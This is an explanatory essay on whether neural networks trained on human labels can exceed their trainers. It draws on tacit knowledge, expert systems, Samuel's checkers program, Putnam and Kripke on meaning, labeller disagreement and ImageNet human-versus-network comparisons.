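# Can a trained network know more about a category than its trainer?

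## What does a trainer know about a category, and how much of it reaches the network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its makers give it examples of a task instead of writing in the rules, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers until the network's answers fit the examples. When each example comes with its correct answer, researchers call the procedure supervised learning. They use it to build programs that sort photographs by subject or flag suspicious patches in medical scans.

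The correct answers used in training often come from people, so the network starts from what those people already know. It might do better than they do by averaging out their mistakes or by responding to differences that none of them had noticed. Whether this happens, and whether the result should be called "knowledge", depends on what those people knew and how much of it training passed on.

In the simplest case, one person goes through a pile of photographs and marks each one "cat" or "not cat". The mark is the label, and the person who chooses the examples and supplies or approves the labels is the trainer. People are very good at this. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007), a paper on keeping automated programs out of websites, proposed a test in which a visitor picks out the cats among twelve photographs of cats and dogs. In user studies, people passed it 99.6% of the time,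 in under 30 seconds.

### Recognising a cat and defining one

A trainer asked to write down what makes a picture a picture of a cat might begin with a small furry animal that has four legs, pointed ears, whiskers and a long tail. That description fits a fox cub but excludes the hairless Sphynx and the tailless Manx, which she would label "cat" without hesitation. She might then turn to biology and define a cat as a member of the species *Felis catus*. This is correct and covers every breed, but it defines cats by ancestry, which a photograph doesn't show. A third attempt could describe only what the camera records, such as two triangles on top of a rounded head with slit pupils below them. This fails when the cat is seen from behind or half hidden by a curtain, and pupils that are slits in sunlight are round in the evening. It also uses words like "head" and "pupil", each of which would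 need its own definition before a computer that has only a grid of brightness values could apply the description.

A trainer's explicit knowledge is what she can state, such as a definition or a list of marks, and her tacit knowledge is what she can reliably do or recognise without being able to state how. The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", and later that we know more than we can tell. His first examples were skills such as cycling and swimming, but he thought recognising a face or a species had the same structure. He pointed out that almost any description of a person fits millions of others, yet we could tell that person from all of them at a glance. The British police of his day had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 slides of features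 such as eyes, lips and chins, and even then the composite was only one clue among others. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks but cannot use them until they have practised at the bedside.

Polanyi's explanation was that we rely on the particulars while attending to the whole. The trainer relies on the position of the ears to recognize a cat, but she attends to the whole animal. Polanyi's claim allows for the particulars to be discovered later. Someone may film a cyclist and work out how she keeps her balance, but the claim requires only that she could ride before anyone had done so.

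He also noted that people can perform a skill perfectly well with an entirely wrong idea of how they do it. In experiments he cited, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects learned to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when questioned. A trainer who wrote her reasons on the back of each photograph might also be wrong about them, even if her labels were good.

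### Expert systems and the knowledge bottleneck

Engineers met this obstacle in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that use a store of if-then rules to give specialist advice and can explain it on request. An engineer usually interviewed a specialist and wrote down the rules the specialist followed. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, described this as turning know-how into "say-how". Specialists were confident that they could do it, but after nearly ten years Michie reckoned that no more than ten systems were earning money. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had called the problem a bottleneck. Tests in Michie's Edinburgh laboratory suggested that it gets worse as the skill gets harder, because more of a complex skill is intuitive and inaccessible to the expert.

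Michie's solution came from watching how experts train apprentices. They mostly present a graded series of cases rather than recite rules, and the apprentice works out the rest. A program that could infer rules from cases would let experts teach it the same way. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986), in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, took it as established that experts are better at supplying good examples and counterexamples than at stating their decision rules.

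The best-known evidence comes from work on soybean diseases in Illinois. In Michie's account, researchers took 307 diagnosed cases, each described by 35 properties, and had a program infer rules from them. They also wrote rules based on interviews with a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen. On 376 new cases, Jacobsen's stated rules were right 83% of the time and the inferred rules more than 99%. Jacobsen reworked his rules until they reached 93%, then adopted the program's instead.

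A later system for the same crop showed a gap in the same direction. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), Michalski, Davis and colleagues tested two sets of rules on 340 cases. The pathologists' stated rules put the correct disease first in 71.8% of cases, and rules inferred from pathologists' diagnoses did so in 97.6%. The gap nearly vanishes if the correct disease can appear anywhere on the system's list of alternatives (96.9% against 100%), so when the stated rules failed to put the correct disease first, they usually still listed it. The paper leaves open whether the 340 cases were separate from those the program had learned from. If they were not, the 97.6% overstates the accuracy of the inferred rules.

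The earlier result also has a problem. Marion Edwards, an analyst, could not recompute the scores of the expert's rules from the publicly archived soybean data. In a note that Bloedorn forwarded to the archive in *Soybean data explanation* (1992), she argues that the archived file differs from the one used in the original study. She also found that for one leaf disease the expert's rule called for normal rainfall or more, while the inferred rule called for normal rainfall or less, and she could not tell which was wrong. The size of the soybean gap is therefore uncertain, but it is easier to believe that there was a gap, given two separate trials and the expert's decision to change his reference rules because of it.

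None of these programs was a neural network, and the experts gave them more than labels. Someone had to decide which properties, such as leaf spots and rainfall, were worth recording, and Michie knew of nobody but the specialist who could do that. The list of properties gave the programs a good deal of explicit knowledge, and a photograph comes with no such list.

### How supervised training works

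Suppose the trainer does supply the list, and it has two measurements for each photograph, the length of the animal's muzzle and the height of its ears, both as a fraction of head width. Each photograph is then a point on graph paper, and the task is to draw a line with the cats on one side and everything else on the other.

A single artificial neuron can draw such a line. It multiplies each measurement by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a further number called the bias, and so gets a score *s*:

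*s* = (muzzle weight × muzzle) + (ear weight × ears) + bias

It then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). An output above 0.5 counts as "cat". The dividing line is where the score is zero, and changing the weights and the bias tilts or shifts the line.

Training begins from arbitrary values. In this example, the muzzle weight starts at −2, the ear weight at 5 and the bias at 0, and there are four invented photographs, two of cats (label 1) and two of dogs (label 0). With these values, the neuron classifies all four as cats. The first dog has a muzzle measurement of 0.9 and an ear measurement of 0.6, which gives a score of −1.8 + 3.0 = 1.2 and an output of 0.77. The label is 0, so the error, label minus output, is −0.77. A common correction rule adds to each weight the error times the measurement that the weight multiplies, and adds the error itself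 to the bias. This changes the muzzle weight to −2.69, the ear weight to 4.54 and the bias to −0.77.

| Photograph | Muzzle | Ears | Label | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Second cat | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| First dog | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Second dog | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

One correction has put all four on the right side of the line. Real training takes much smaller steps and goes through the examples many times, but the operation is the same.

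The trainer keeps some photographs out of the corrections to test how well the neuron classifies images it wasn't trained on. Suppose one shows a French bulldog with a muzzle length of 0.2 and an ear height of 0.6. The neuron outputs 0.80, which means cat. More training will not fix this error, because the bulldog, the first cat and the first dog all have the same ear height, and the cat's muzzle length falls between those of the two dogs. No straight line can put both dogs on one side and the cat on the other. Separating them requires a boundary that bends or a different measurement.

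A network of many neurons can find complicated boundaries and work directly from pictures. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) uses the example of a map, on which a single neuron can't find the border between two territories if the border is crooked. A network arranges its neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next, and this allows far more complicated boundaries. Nobody has to measure muzzles, because the network can take a whole picture as its input. A grey picture 50 pixels wide and 50 high is a list of 2,500 brightness values between 0 and 1, so each picture is a point in a space of 2,500 dimensions instead of the two of a map. All the cat pictures lie in some region of that space, which nobody can visualise, and training is a search for that region's boundary.

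The routine is otherwise the same as in the small example. The pixel values go in, each layer computes its outputs from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives a score for "cat" (or one score per category, if there are several). The training program compares the score with the label. It then works back through the layers to calculate which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly that way. Engineers call this backward calculation "backpropagation". After many passes, they stop training and run the network on the photographs they set aside.

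### What the labels carry

The trainer's judgement of a photograph enters the arithmetic only as the 0 or 1 from which the program subtracts the output. Her reasons for that judgement don't enter it, whether or not she could have stated them. The first dog's label changed three numbers in the neuron, and it would have changed them in the same way if she had chosen it by looking at the tail or the collar, or by tossing a coin.

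The labels also carry little information. A choice between "cat" and "not cat" conveys at most one bit, so ten thousand labels convey at most 1,250 bytes, less than a printed page of text. Nearly everything else the network learns about cats has to come from the photographs.

The trainer also teaches the network by choosing its examples. If they include no hairless cats, the network will classify a Sphynx correctly only by luck or because it resembles other cats. If every example labeled "not cat" is a dog, the network needs to learn only what separates cats from dogs, and its answer for a fox cub is unpredictable. The trainer may be no better at explaining her choice of examples than at explaining her labels.

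Polanyi had described this situation between two people. To define a word for an external thing, we must ultimately point at instances of it, and pointing leaves a gap that the learner has to bridge by his own effort. Polanyi wrote that a learner who manages this has discovered something the teacher was not able to tell him.

In a network, a set of features fills the gap. A feature is a property of the input that the network has learned to respond to and uses in its answers. In the small example, a person chose the features, which were muzzle length and ear height. When the input is raw pixels, nobody chooses them. Training adjusts the weights in the early and middle layers to reduce the errors, until the neurons there respond to whatever properties of the pictures help to get the labels right. The procedure doesn't require these to be the properties that the trainer uses to recognize cats,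 or even properties of cats.

Results on the photographs from the website test allow a rough comparison of the approaches. A program that used colour alone told cats from dogs correctly only 56.9% of the time, and experts expected that beating 60% would be difficult. Golle's *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (2008) reports 82.7% accuracy for a program that learned only the boundary between cats and dogs, using colour and texture features Golle had specified. In 2014, a network that learned its own features won a public contest on cat and dog photographs with 98.9% correct, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014). Other things also changed between 2008 and 2014, so learned features don't account for the whole gain.

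### Trainer, designer and label source

In the story of one person and her photographs, the trainer also supplies the labels. In practice, several parties may share the work. The contest photographs came from the collection behind the website test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets online, describes the people who sorted them as staff at thousands of animal shelters. They were the label source, meaning whatever determined the label. They presumably had the animal in front of them and could be sure of a case that the photograph leaves doubtful. The contest's organisers were closer to being the trainer, because they chose which photographs and labels the entrants would get. The winner, Pierre Sermanet, who had written his software during his doctorate, was the designer, meaning the person who chooses the network's structure and learning rule.

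A designer can pass on knowledge too. Sermanet's software used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, so that a pattern counts as the same pattern wherever it appears. The network did not have to learn this general fact about pictures from examples of cats.

Labels don't have to come from a person. Michie described a student, Helmut Braun, who set out to build a program to predict the movement of the Dow Jones share index over fourteen days. Braun had a professional forecaster's decisions from the past few years and a record of what the index had actually done. He trained on both, and Michie thought that in general the record of events should give the better program. The examples and the trainer were the same in both cases, but only the forecaster's decisions included the forecaster's mistakes.

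Medical data show the same split, sometimes within one paper. Michalski and colleagues labeled 286 breast cancer patients by their condition five years after surgery, so a program that matches every label has predicted what happened to the patients. Their labels for 148 patients with diseases of the lymphatic system were diagnoses that nobody had verified, so a program that matches all of them would also repeat any mistakes the doctors made.

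A network may also have had more than one trainer. FastML's *Classifying images with a pre-trained deep network* notes that the public version of Sermanet's software was already trained on ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures. If his winning entry started from that version, it had learned from other people's labels before it was trained on any from the shelters.

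## What would it mean to know more than the trainer, and who decides what is correct?

People were arguing about whether a machine could outdo its maker long before anyone trained a neural network. In the 1840s the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything, but that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

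Lovelace's claim was about methods, and it did not rule out a machine producing answers that nobody had yet. Astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers describing irregularities in the moon's motion, and the published calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of them. Lovelace expected the engine to eliminate calculation errors, so she already accepted that a machine could be more accurate than the people who gave it a method.

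Turing (1950) replied to her in a paper on whether machines can think. He said machines often surprised him because he had not worked out beforehand what they would do. He thought people who ruled out such surprises were assuming that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. He also proposed that engineers write a simple program and educate it like a child, instead of programming an adult's behaviour in full. The machine's teacher, he wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

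Turing explained that when a machine learns, only its minor rules change. In the single neuron that learned to tell cats from dogs, for example, the correction rule stays fixed and only the weights and the bias change. But Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive evidence for his views, and he did not count his own attempt to teach a machine as a real success. His point about the teacher's ignorance of what goes on inside the pupil also doesn't establish how able the pupil is, because a teacher can be just as ignorant about a pupil who is worse than she is at everything.

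### A program that outplayed its author

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote its program.

His program looked several moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of measurements, like the neuron's score. Samuel supplied a measure of which side had more pieces and a list of 38 properties of the board, of which the program used 16 at a time. The program set the weights, including whether each property counted for or against a position. It compared its first score for a position with the score it reached after play had moved on and it had looked further ahead. It then changed the weights to bring the first score closer to the later one, and replaced properties that seemed to contribute little.

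Samuel's account of the tests is more modest than his headline claim. In the first series of 28 games, the program played extremely poorly at first. Some fairly good amateurs later found it tricky but beatable, and by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player", though it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a corner of the board. That may be enough to beat an author who is an average player, but it is well short of mastery.

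Samuel also kept some decisions for himself, including the fixed rule that having more pieces is good. If the rule were reversed, he noted, the program would play the version of the game in which you try to lose your pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. He tried to include the concepts that expert players seemed to use, but he couldn't define some of them. He found a few of the properties on his list more or less by accident, and these had nothing to do with the usual lore of the game.

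The mathematician Norbert Wiener concluded from programs of this kind that machines "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). He credited the draughts programs with originality in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy. Samuel himself disagreed, writing in the same journal a few months later that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He meant that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

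Wiener and Samuel can both be right. Wiener was talking about moves that the programmer had not foreseen and could not have beaten, while Samuel was talking about where the goal and the procedure came from. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, written for Fortune magazine, Burck (1964) took a view close to Samuel's, that a computer's conclusions follow logically from the data and program fed into it. This is also true of a trained network, but its data may contain patterns that nobody has noticed, so "what has been put in" can include more than anyone knew.

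Samuel's draughts program learned by playing, not from a person's labels, and the rules of the game determined who won, so its designer could lose to it and know that he had lost. No such rules determine whether a network trained on someone's labels is correct. If its makers score it against those labels, every departure from the trainer counts as a mistake, and the best it can do is match her. To find that it had done better, they would need another standard, and they would have to define "better".

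### Five ways to exceed a trainer

Suppose a gamekeeper labels 10,000 photographs from cameras in a Scottish wood, marking each animal "wildcat" or "domestic cat". The two look alike. A designer trains a network on the gamekeeper's labels. Biologists then catch 500 animals whose photographs the network has not seen and use DNA to establish their ancestry. We assume for now that every animal is clearly one or the other. The gamekeeper has written a list of marks, such as a thick, blunt tail, and sorting the animals by this list gets 400 of the 500 right. The gamekeeper labels 460 correctly, and the network labels 475 correctly. These figures are invented, but they allow five comparisons.

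| Comparison | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| More than the trainer can state | The network beats her written list (475 against 400). |
| More accurate than the trainer's labels | The network beats her own labels (475 against 460). |
| Finer distinctions | The network's scores separate animals to which she gives the same label, such as the wildcats of two valleys. |
| Cues unknown to the trainer | The network's answers depend on something she has never looked at, such as the spacing of the stripes on the neck. |
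| Wider understanding of the category | The network has a better grasp of what a wildcat is, how it lives and what would count as evidence that an animal is one. |

Beating the gamekeeper's written list is easy, because a network that only copied her judgement would get 60 more animals right than the list does. The soybean results also show an improvement over written rules. They don't show how the inferred rules would have done against the plant pathologist's own judgement of a diseased plant.

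Only the DNA results show that the network is more accurate than the gamekeeper's labels. If it avoids 25 of her 40 mistakes but makes 10 new ones, it makes 25 in total. It would then disagree with her about 35 animals and score 93% against her labels, while a network that copied all her labels, including the mistakes, would score 100%. The network is more accurate on average, but because of its 10 new mistakes, the gamekeeper is still the better one to ask about some animals.

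It is hard to establish that a network draws finer distinctions than its trainer can. The network might give scores near 0.98 to the wildcats of one valley and near 0.80 to those of the other. The gamekeeper called them all "wildcat", but she had only two labels to choose from and may be able to tell the two groups apart. To compare them fairly, we would have to ask her to try, and check that the scores reflect the animals and not, say, the light in the two valleys.

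A network can use cues unknown to its trainer without being any more accurate. It might correctly identify from their necks the same 460 animals that the gamekeeper identifies from their tails. The cue may also be in the background. If most of the cameras that photographed wildcats stood among pines, the network may have learned to respond to pine needles. It would then have picked up a pattern that the gamekeeper had not noticed in her own photographs, but the pattern would not be a fact about wildcats.

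The gamekeeper almost certainly has a wider understanding than a network trained only on her pictures and labels. She knows that a wildcat that loses its tail is still a wildcat, that its kittens take after both parents, and that a blurred photograph is poor evidence. The network produces one score per picture. Programs trained on large collections of text can answer questions about all these things, but they did not learn the answers from her labels.

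### Can a network correct the people who define the category?

That example relied largely on the DNA test to settle what was correct. Without it, one can object that people made the category "cat", so they decide what belongs in it, and a network that disagrees with them is wrong.

This objection treats setting a standard and applying it as the same act. People defined "prime number", yet many would call 91 prime, although it is 7 × 13. A calculator can correct them because their own definition settles the case. The trainer who tried to define a cat found no definition that could settle which photographs show one. Without such a definition, what settles a case, apart from the viewer's judgment, depends on the category.

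### Elms, beeches and cats

Philosophers traditionally made two assumptions about meaning, which Cohen (2008) sets out in *Putnam*. One is that knowing what a word means is being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that they cannot both be true.

Putnam used himself as an example. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and deRosset quotes him admitting that his concept of the one tree was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet his word "elm" applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, so he would have been wrong to point at a beech and call it an elm. As Putnam put it in *Meaning and reference* (1973), "'meanings' just ain't in the head". Since his concept was the same for both words, something outside his mind must have made the difference.

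Part of the difference comes from other people. Putnam suggested that every language community divides its linguistic labour, so that for some words only certain speakers know how to recognise the thing and everyone else relies on them. Sanson, in a course guide to Putnam's argument, mentions aluminium and molybdenum as another pair that ordinary speakers rely on experts to tell apart.

What a word covers depends partly on the things themselves. In a passage from *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam considers someone who points to a glass and says that this liquid is called water. She assumes the liquid is the same as most of what people around her have called water. If the glass holds gin, she has made a mistake about the liquid and has not given "water" a new meaning. Putnam held that the word covered the same stuff in 1750 as in 1950, so people could be wrong about what was water before anyone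 knew the chemistry that would show their mistake.

Saul Kripke argued similarly in his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*. Suppose a dictionary describes a tiger as a large, striped, four-legged cat. A tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger. Explorers might also find animals that look just like the ones described but turn out, on dissection, to be reptiles, and we would say that these only looked like tigers. So fitting the description is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a tiger. The description helps us find tigers, but an animal is a tiger because it is the same kind of animal as the ones we found.

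Putnam and Kripke both applied this to cats. Putnam imagined discovering that cats are robots controlled from Mars, and Kripke imagined discovering that they are demons. They agreed that we should then say cats had never been animals, not that cats had never existed. Everyone who had ever used the word would have been wrong about something as basic as whether cats are animals.

If they are right, the objection fails for this sort of category. If Putnam had labelled photographs of trees, a botanist could have corrected many of his labels, although his English was perfect. A network trained on botanists' labels could have corrected them too. A study of descent could in turn show that the botanists had always been wrong to class a certain tree with the elms, because it came from a different lineage.

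John Searle replied that Putnam's concepts of elm and beech were different, since Putnam knew that elms are not beeches and that experts could tell them apart. His reply may show that meanings are in the head, but it makes little difference to a trainer. A trainer who thinks of an elm as "the tree that experts call an elm" still relies on experts to decide whether she has labelled one correctly.

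The word "same" causes more trouble, because pointing at an animal does not show which kind of sameness matters. A tabby in the garden is the same species as a Sphynx, the same sort of pet as a spaniel, and in the same family as a lion. People's interests therefore help to draw the category after all, and those interests need not follow science. Botanists classify tomatoes as fruit, but that gives a greengrocer no reason to move them next to the apples.

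A category may also have no natural boundary. Wildcats breed with domestic cats, so many cats in a real wood have ancestors of both kinds. A DNA test might show that one of them has 15% domestic ancestry, but no measurement will show whether that is too much for a wildcat, so biologists have to choose a limit. A network could be better than the gamekeeper or the biologists at estimating the percentage from a photograph, but it can be right about the limit only by matching the one the biologists chose.

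### Is there a further fact about the category?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, argues that many questions about category membership are like the question about the limit. In *Neural Categories*, an essay on Read the Sequences, he imagines a conveyor belt carrying two kinds of object. The typical "blegg" is blue, egg-shaped and furry, glows in the dark and contains the metal vanadium. The typical "rube" is a smooth red cube that doesn't glow and contains palladium.

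He then describes two networks that predict an object's unseen properties from the ones already seen. In the first, every property connects directly to every other, and no unit stands for "blegg". Given a furry, egg-shaped object that is reddish purple, this network still predicts that it glows and contains vanadium. In the second, each property connects only to a central unit that stands for the category. This design is faster and needs fewer connections, 5 instead of 10 for five properties and 100 instead of 4,950 for a hundred. Yudkowsky guesses that the brain is closer to the second design.

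In the following essay, Yudkowsky argues that once we know an object's colour, shape, texture, glow and metal, there is no further fact about whether it is really a blegg. The question still feels open because, in a mind with a central unit for the category, that unit can remain unsettled even when every property is known.

On this view, being more correct about a category means better predicting the properties that go with it. Anyone can test those predictions by switching off the light or breaking the object open, and nobody has to decide what counts as a blegg. The view is closer to Putnam's than it sounds, because the metal inside is one of the five properties. The two views would disagree about a furry blue egg that contains palladium. Someone who follows Putnam could say that its composition determines what it is, whereas for Yudkowsky we already know everything about it and only have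 to pick a bin.

Yudkowsky also thinks that sorting by category can make patterns harder to notice. Suppose that sea-blue objects never glow. A person who saw twenty of them together in the dark would notice, but she probably wouldn't if the same twenty were scattered among a hundred other bleggs and rubes. The gamekeeper may likewise miss a pattern among the wildcats of the two valleys. Once she recognises an animal as a wildcat, she has little reason to compare it with the others.

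### Facts on file

The objection is even weaker when the category is a patient's sex as recorded in a hospital file. Suppose an eye doctor collects photographs of retinas, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and takes each patient's sex from the files. She is the trainer, but the files are the label source. She did not determine anyone's sex by looking at a retina, and she may not know how to. Researchers have trained networks to do this, and such a network outperforms her at the task without overruling any judgement she made.

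The network is scored against the record, which contains clerks' mistakes. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a network that is right about every patient will score 99%. If it reproduced some of the clerks' mistakes, it would score higher but be less accurate about the patients. Showing that a network is more accurate than the record would require another source, such as the patients themselves or a test of their chromosomes. Sources may disagree even when none is wrong, because one file may hold a person's legal sex and another the sex that a midwife noted at birth. The trainer has to say which of these facts she wants the network to predict.

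### Offensive remarks and cute kittens

"Cute" has no equivalent of a DNA or chromosome test. A kitten is cute because people respond to it in a certain way, and if nobody had ever responded that way to anything, the word would have nothing to describe. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent. "Offensive" is at least partly response-dependent, and many companies train networks to find offensive comments.

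Suppose that 100 people judge whether each comment in a collection is offensive, and the trainer treats the majority's verdict as correct. On half of the comments, 90 of the 100 agree, and on the other half only 60 do. A rater picked at random will therefore match the majority 75% of the time overall. A network could in principle match the majority on every comment without taking offence at any of them, and it would then predict the group's verdict much better than a typical rater.

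The network could not show that the group is wrong in the way that a DNA test can show that the gamekeeper is wrong. If all 100 raters find a remark harmless and the network marks it as offensive, only further human reactions could show that the network is right. The remark might contain a slang term that the raters would object to once somebody explained it, or it might hurt the people it is aimed at, none of whom was among the 100. In both cases, people who are better informed or have more at stake correct the raters, and the network was right only insofar as it predicted what those people would say.

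Some researchers reject the majority verdict as a standard. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty listed the belief that each example has one correct label as one of the myths of data labelling. They had asked crowds of online workers to mark how medical terms in a sentence relate. They argued that disagreement, usually treated as carelessness, often shows that the sentence or the category is unclear.

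Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested the carelessness explanation in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They collected about 50 judgements on each of several hundred pairs of sentences, asking how likely one sentence was to be true given the other. If people had only made random slips around a single right answer, the judgements on each pair should have clustered around it. For a sizeable minority of pairs, the judgements formed more than one cluster. This is good evidence that people read those sentences differently, though it can't show that every reading was equally defensible.

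Training does not have to throw the disagreement away. Suppose the single neuron trains on all 100 labels for a comment that 60 raters call offensive, and its output for that comment is *o*. The 60 labels of 1 each push the output up in proportion to 1 − *o*, and the 40 labels of 0 each pull it down in proportion to *o*. The pushes and pulls balance when

60 × (1 − *o*) = 40 × *o*,

which gives *o* = 0.6. The output settles at the share of raters who took offence. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran went further in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022) and gave their network a separate output for each rater. On hate speech and emotion, it predicted the majority's verdict about as well as a network trained on that verdict alone, or better, and it kept a record of who would disagree.

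Disagreement means different things in different categories. If two gamekeepers disagree about an animal's ancestry, at least one is wrong, however many colleagues agree with her, though they can reasonably disagree about how much domestic ancestry a wildcat can have. When raters disagree about whether a remark is offensive, the split between them may be the most exact answer available. If 60 of 100 raters objected, that is a recorded fact, like an entry in a patient's record, and a network can predict it more accurately than the trainer can. But the trainer chose those 100 people. If she had chosen another 100 and 40 of them had objected, the network's prediction that a majority would find the remark offensive would have been counted as a mistake.

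## Do networks recognise everyday categories better than people do?

People seldom disagree about whether a photograph shows a coffee mug, so ordinary objects and animals should allow a cleaner comparison between networks and people than offensive remarks do. Researchers have mostly made that comparison on ImageNet, the database which was also used to train the public version of Sermanet's software. In 2010 a laboratory at Stanford University began running a yearly contest on part of it. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, from coffee mugs to Border terriers, and then tested them on 100,000 more whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as right if one of the five matched the label.

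### A student against GoogLeNet

The winner in 2014 was Google's GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that missed 6.7% of the test photographs. Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student, tried to measure how many a person would miss, and described the attempt in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014). He built a web page that showed each photograph beside the 1,000 category names, with 13 example pictures for each name. His labmates found the task very hard, and still missed as many as 13–15% after he used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 names. He then took the test himself, practising on 500 photographs before working through 1,500 from the test at about one a minute. He missed 5.1% of the 1,500, and GoogLeNet missed 6.8%.

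The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), also describes another volunteer, who practised on only 100 photographs and then labelled 258. This person missed 12.0% and GoogLeNet missed 5.8%. Nearly half of the person's misses came from overlooking the right name on the list, which has little to do with eyesight. Karpathy concluded that human accuracy depends on a person's effort and expertise. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get the error down to 3%.

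In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with an error rate of 4.94% on the ImageNet test and called this the first published case of surpassing people on it. The human error rate of 5.1% was Karpathy's alone, after a week's work. On 1,500 photographs, the gap between the two rates comes to two or three pictures, so another draw of photographs could easily have reversed it. The paper also warned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

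### Dog breeds and coffee mugs

Karpathy's mistakes were of a different kind from GoogLeNet's. The organisers' paper sorted both sets by cause, and the main causes were these:

| Cause of the mistake | Share of Karpathy's mistakes | Share of GoogLeNet's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 37% | 7% |
| Unaware that the category was on the list | 24% | does not apply |
| Several objects in the picture | 16% | 24% |
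| Small or thin object | none | 21% |
| Colour or contrast filter on the picture | none | 13% |
| Drawing, toy, statue or similar | none | 6% |

Few people have learned to tell apart the 118 kinds of dog in ImageNet. Karpathy thought he had become very good at it by the end, but he had only 13 example pictures of each breed, while GoogLeNet had trained on about a thousand pictures per category. If all 13 Kelpies were black, he could wrongly rule out a brown one.

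The dog labels were also unusually good. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trace them to captions that the dogs' owners often wrote on the photo-sharing site Flickr. An owner usually knows the breed without working it out from a photograph. GoogLeNet could therefore tell breeds apart better than Karpathy, but that doesn't make it more accurate than the people whose captions it learned from.

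Shankar and colleagues also ran a much more careful comparison. They dropped the five-guess rule, because anyone shown a turtle could name all five of ImageNet's turtle categories and be sure to score. Allowing one guess and one correct label would have been too strict, since a photograph can show several categories. One photograph of a groom, a gown and a bow tie is labelled "picket fence", after the fence in the background. So three of the researchers went through 40,000 photographs, checked the categories that 72 networks had proposed for each, and recorded the ones they judged correct. A single guess then counted as right if it matched any of these.

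The five people who took the test also wrote the paper. They practised for about two months on a set of 3,000 photographs, with special drills on dogs, monkeys and insects. They wrote a guide to 431 of the categories and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. Then they labelled 2,000 new photographs, which took a median of 36 hours. Half of the new photographs came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a later collection whose makers had followed the original procedure as closely as they could. The best network had trained on a billion pictures from Instagram.

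| Percentage correct | ImageNet, all | ImageNetV2, all | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the lowest overall score | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person with the highest ImageNet score | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| Best network | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

On the 590 categories of objects, even the weakest of the five people beat the best network. The networks lost between five and eight points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. Each person's overall score changed by less than one point, although none of the five had practised on ImageNetV2. All five people got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks got the same 27 wrong, and most of those showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

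The test-takers had a possible advantage because they had also written the answer key. Three of them had reviewed the test photographs in the previous year, then avoided them for six months. The two who had never seen the photographs scored 95.7% and 97.3% on ImageNet, so memory can't explain the result. A shared misconception is harder to rule out, because if the guide gave a wrong identifying feature for some breed, all five might have followed it both in the test and when they reviewed the answers.

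*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) rescored the best of the five people with updated labels and found that newer networks had overtaken that person overall. The person still did slightly better than the networks on objects, getting 99.0% correct, but got 95.4% on animals and other organisms. The networks' overall lead thus depended on categories such as dog breeds, which the person had begun to study only for the experiment.

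### When the network and the answer key disagree

One ImageNet photograph is labelled "Saharan horned viper". Annotators in Prague decided that it showed a sidewinder, an American snake that evolved separately to look almost the same. A non-expert could not have identified the snake from the picture alone. The annotators traced the photograph online to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A network that answered "sidewinder" would have been correct but marked wrong.

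ImageNet contains such labels because of how its makers collected them. Karpathy explains that they searched the web for a name such as "Border terrier" and asked online workers whether each picture showed one. A worker shown a plausible picture of the named snake can say yes without comparing it with other snakes, so the label often comes from the search term.

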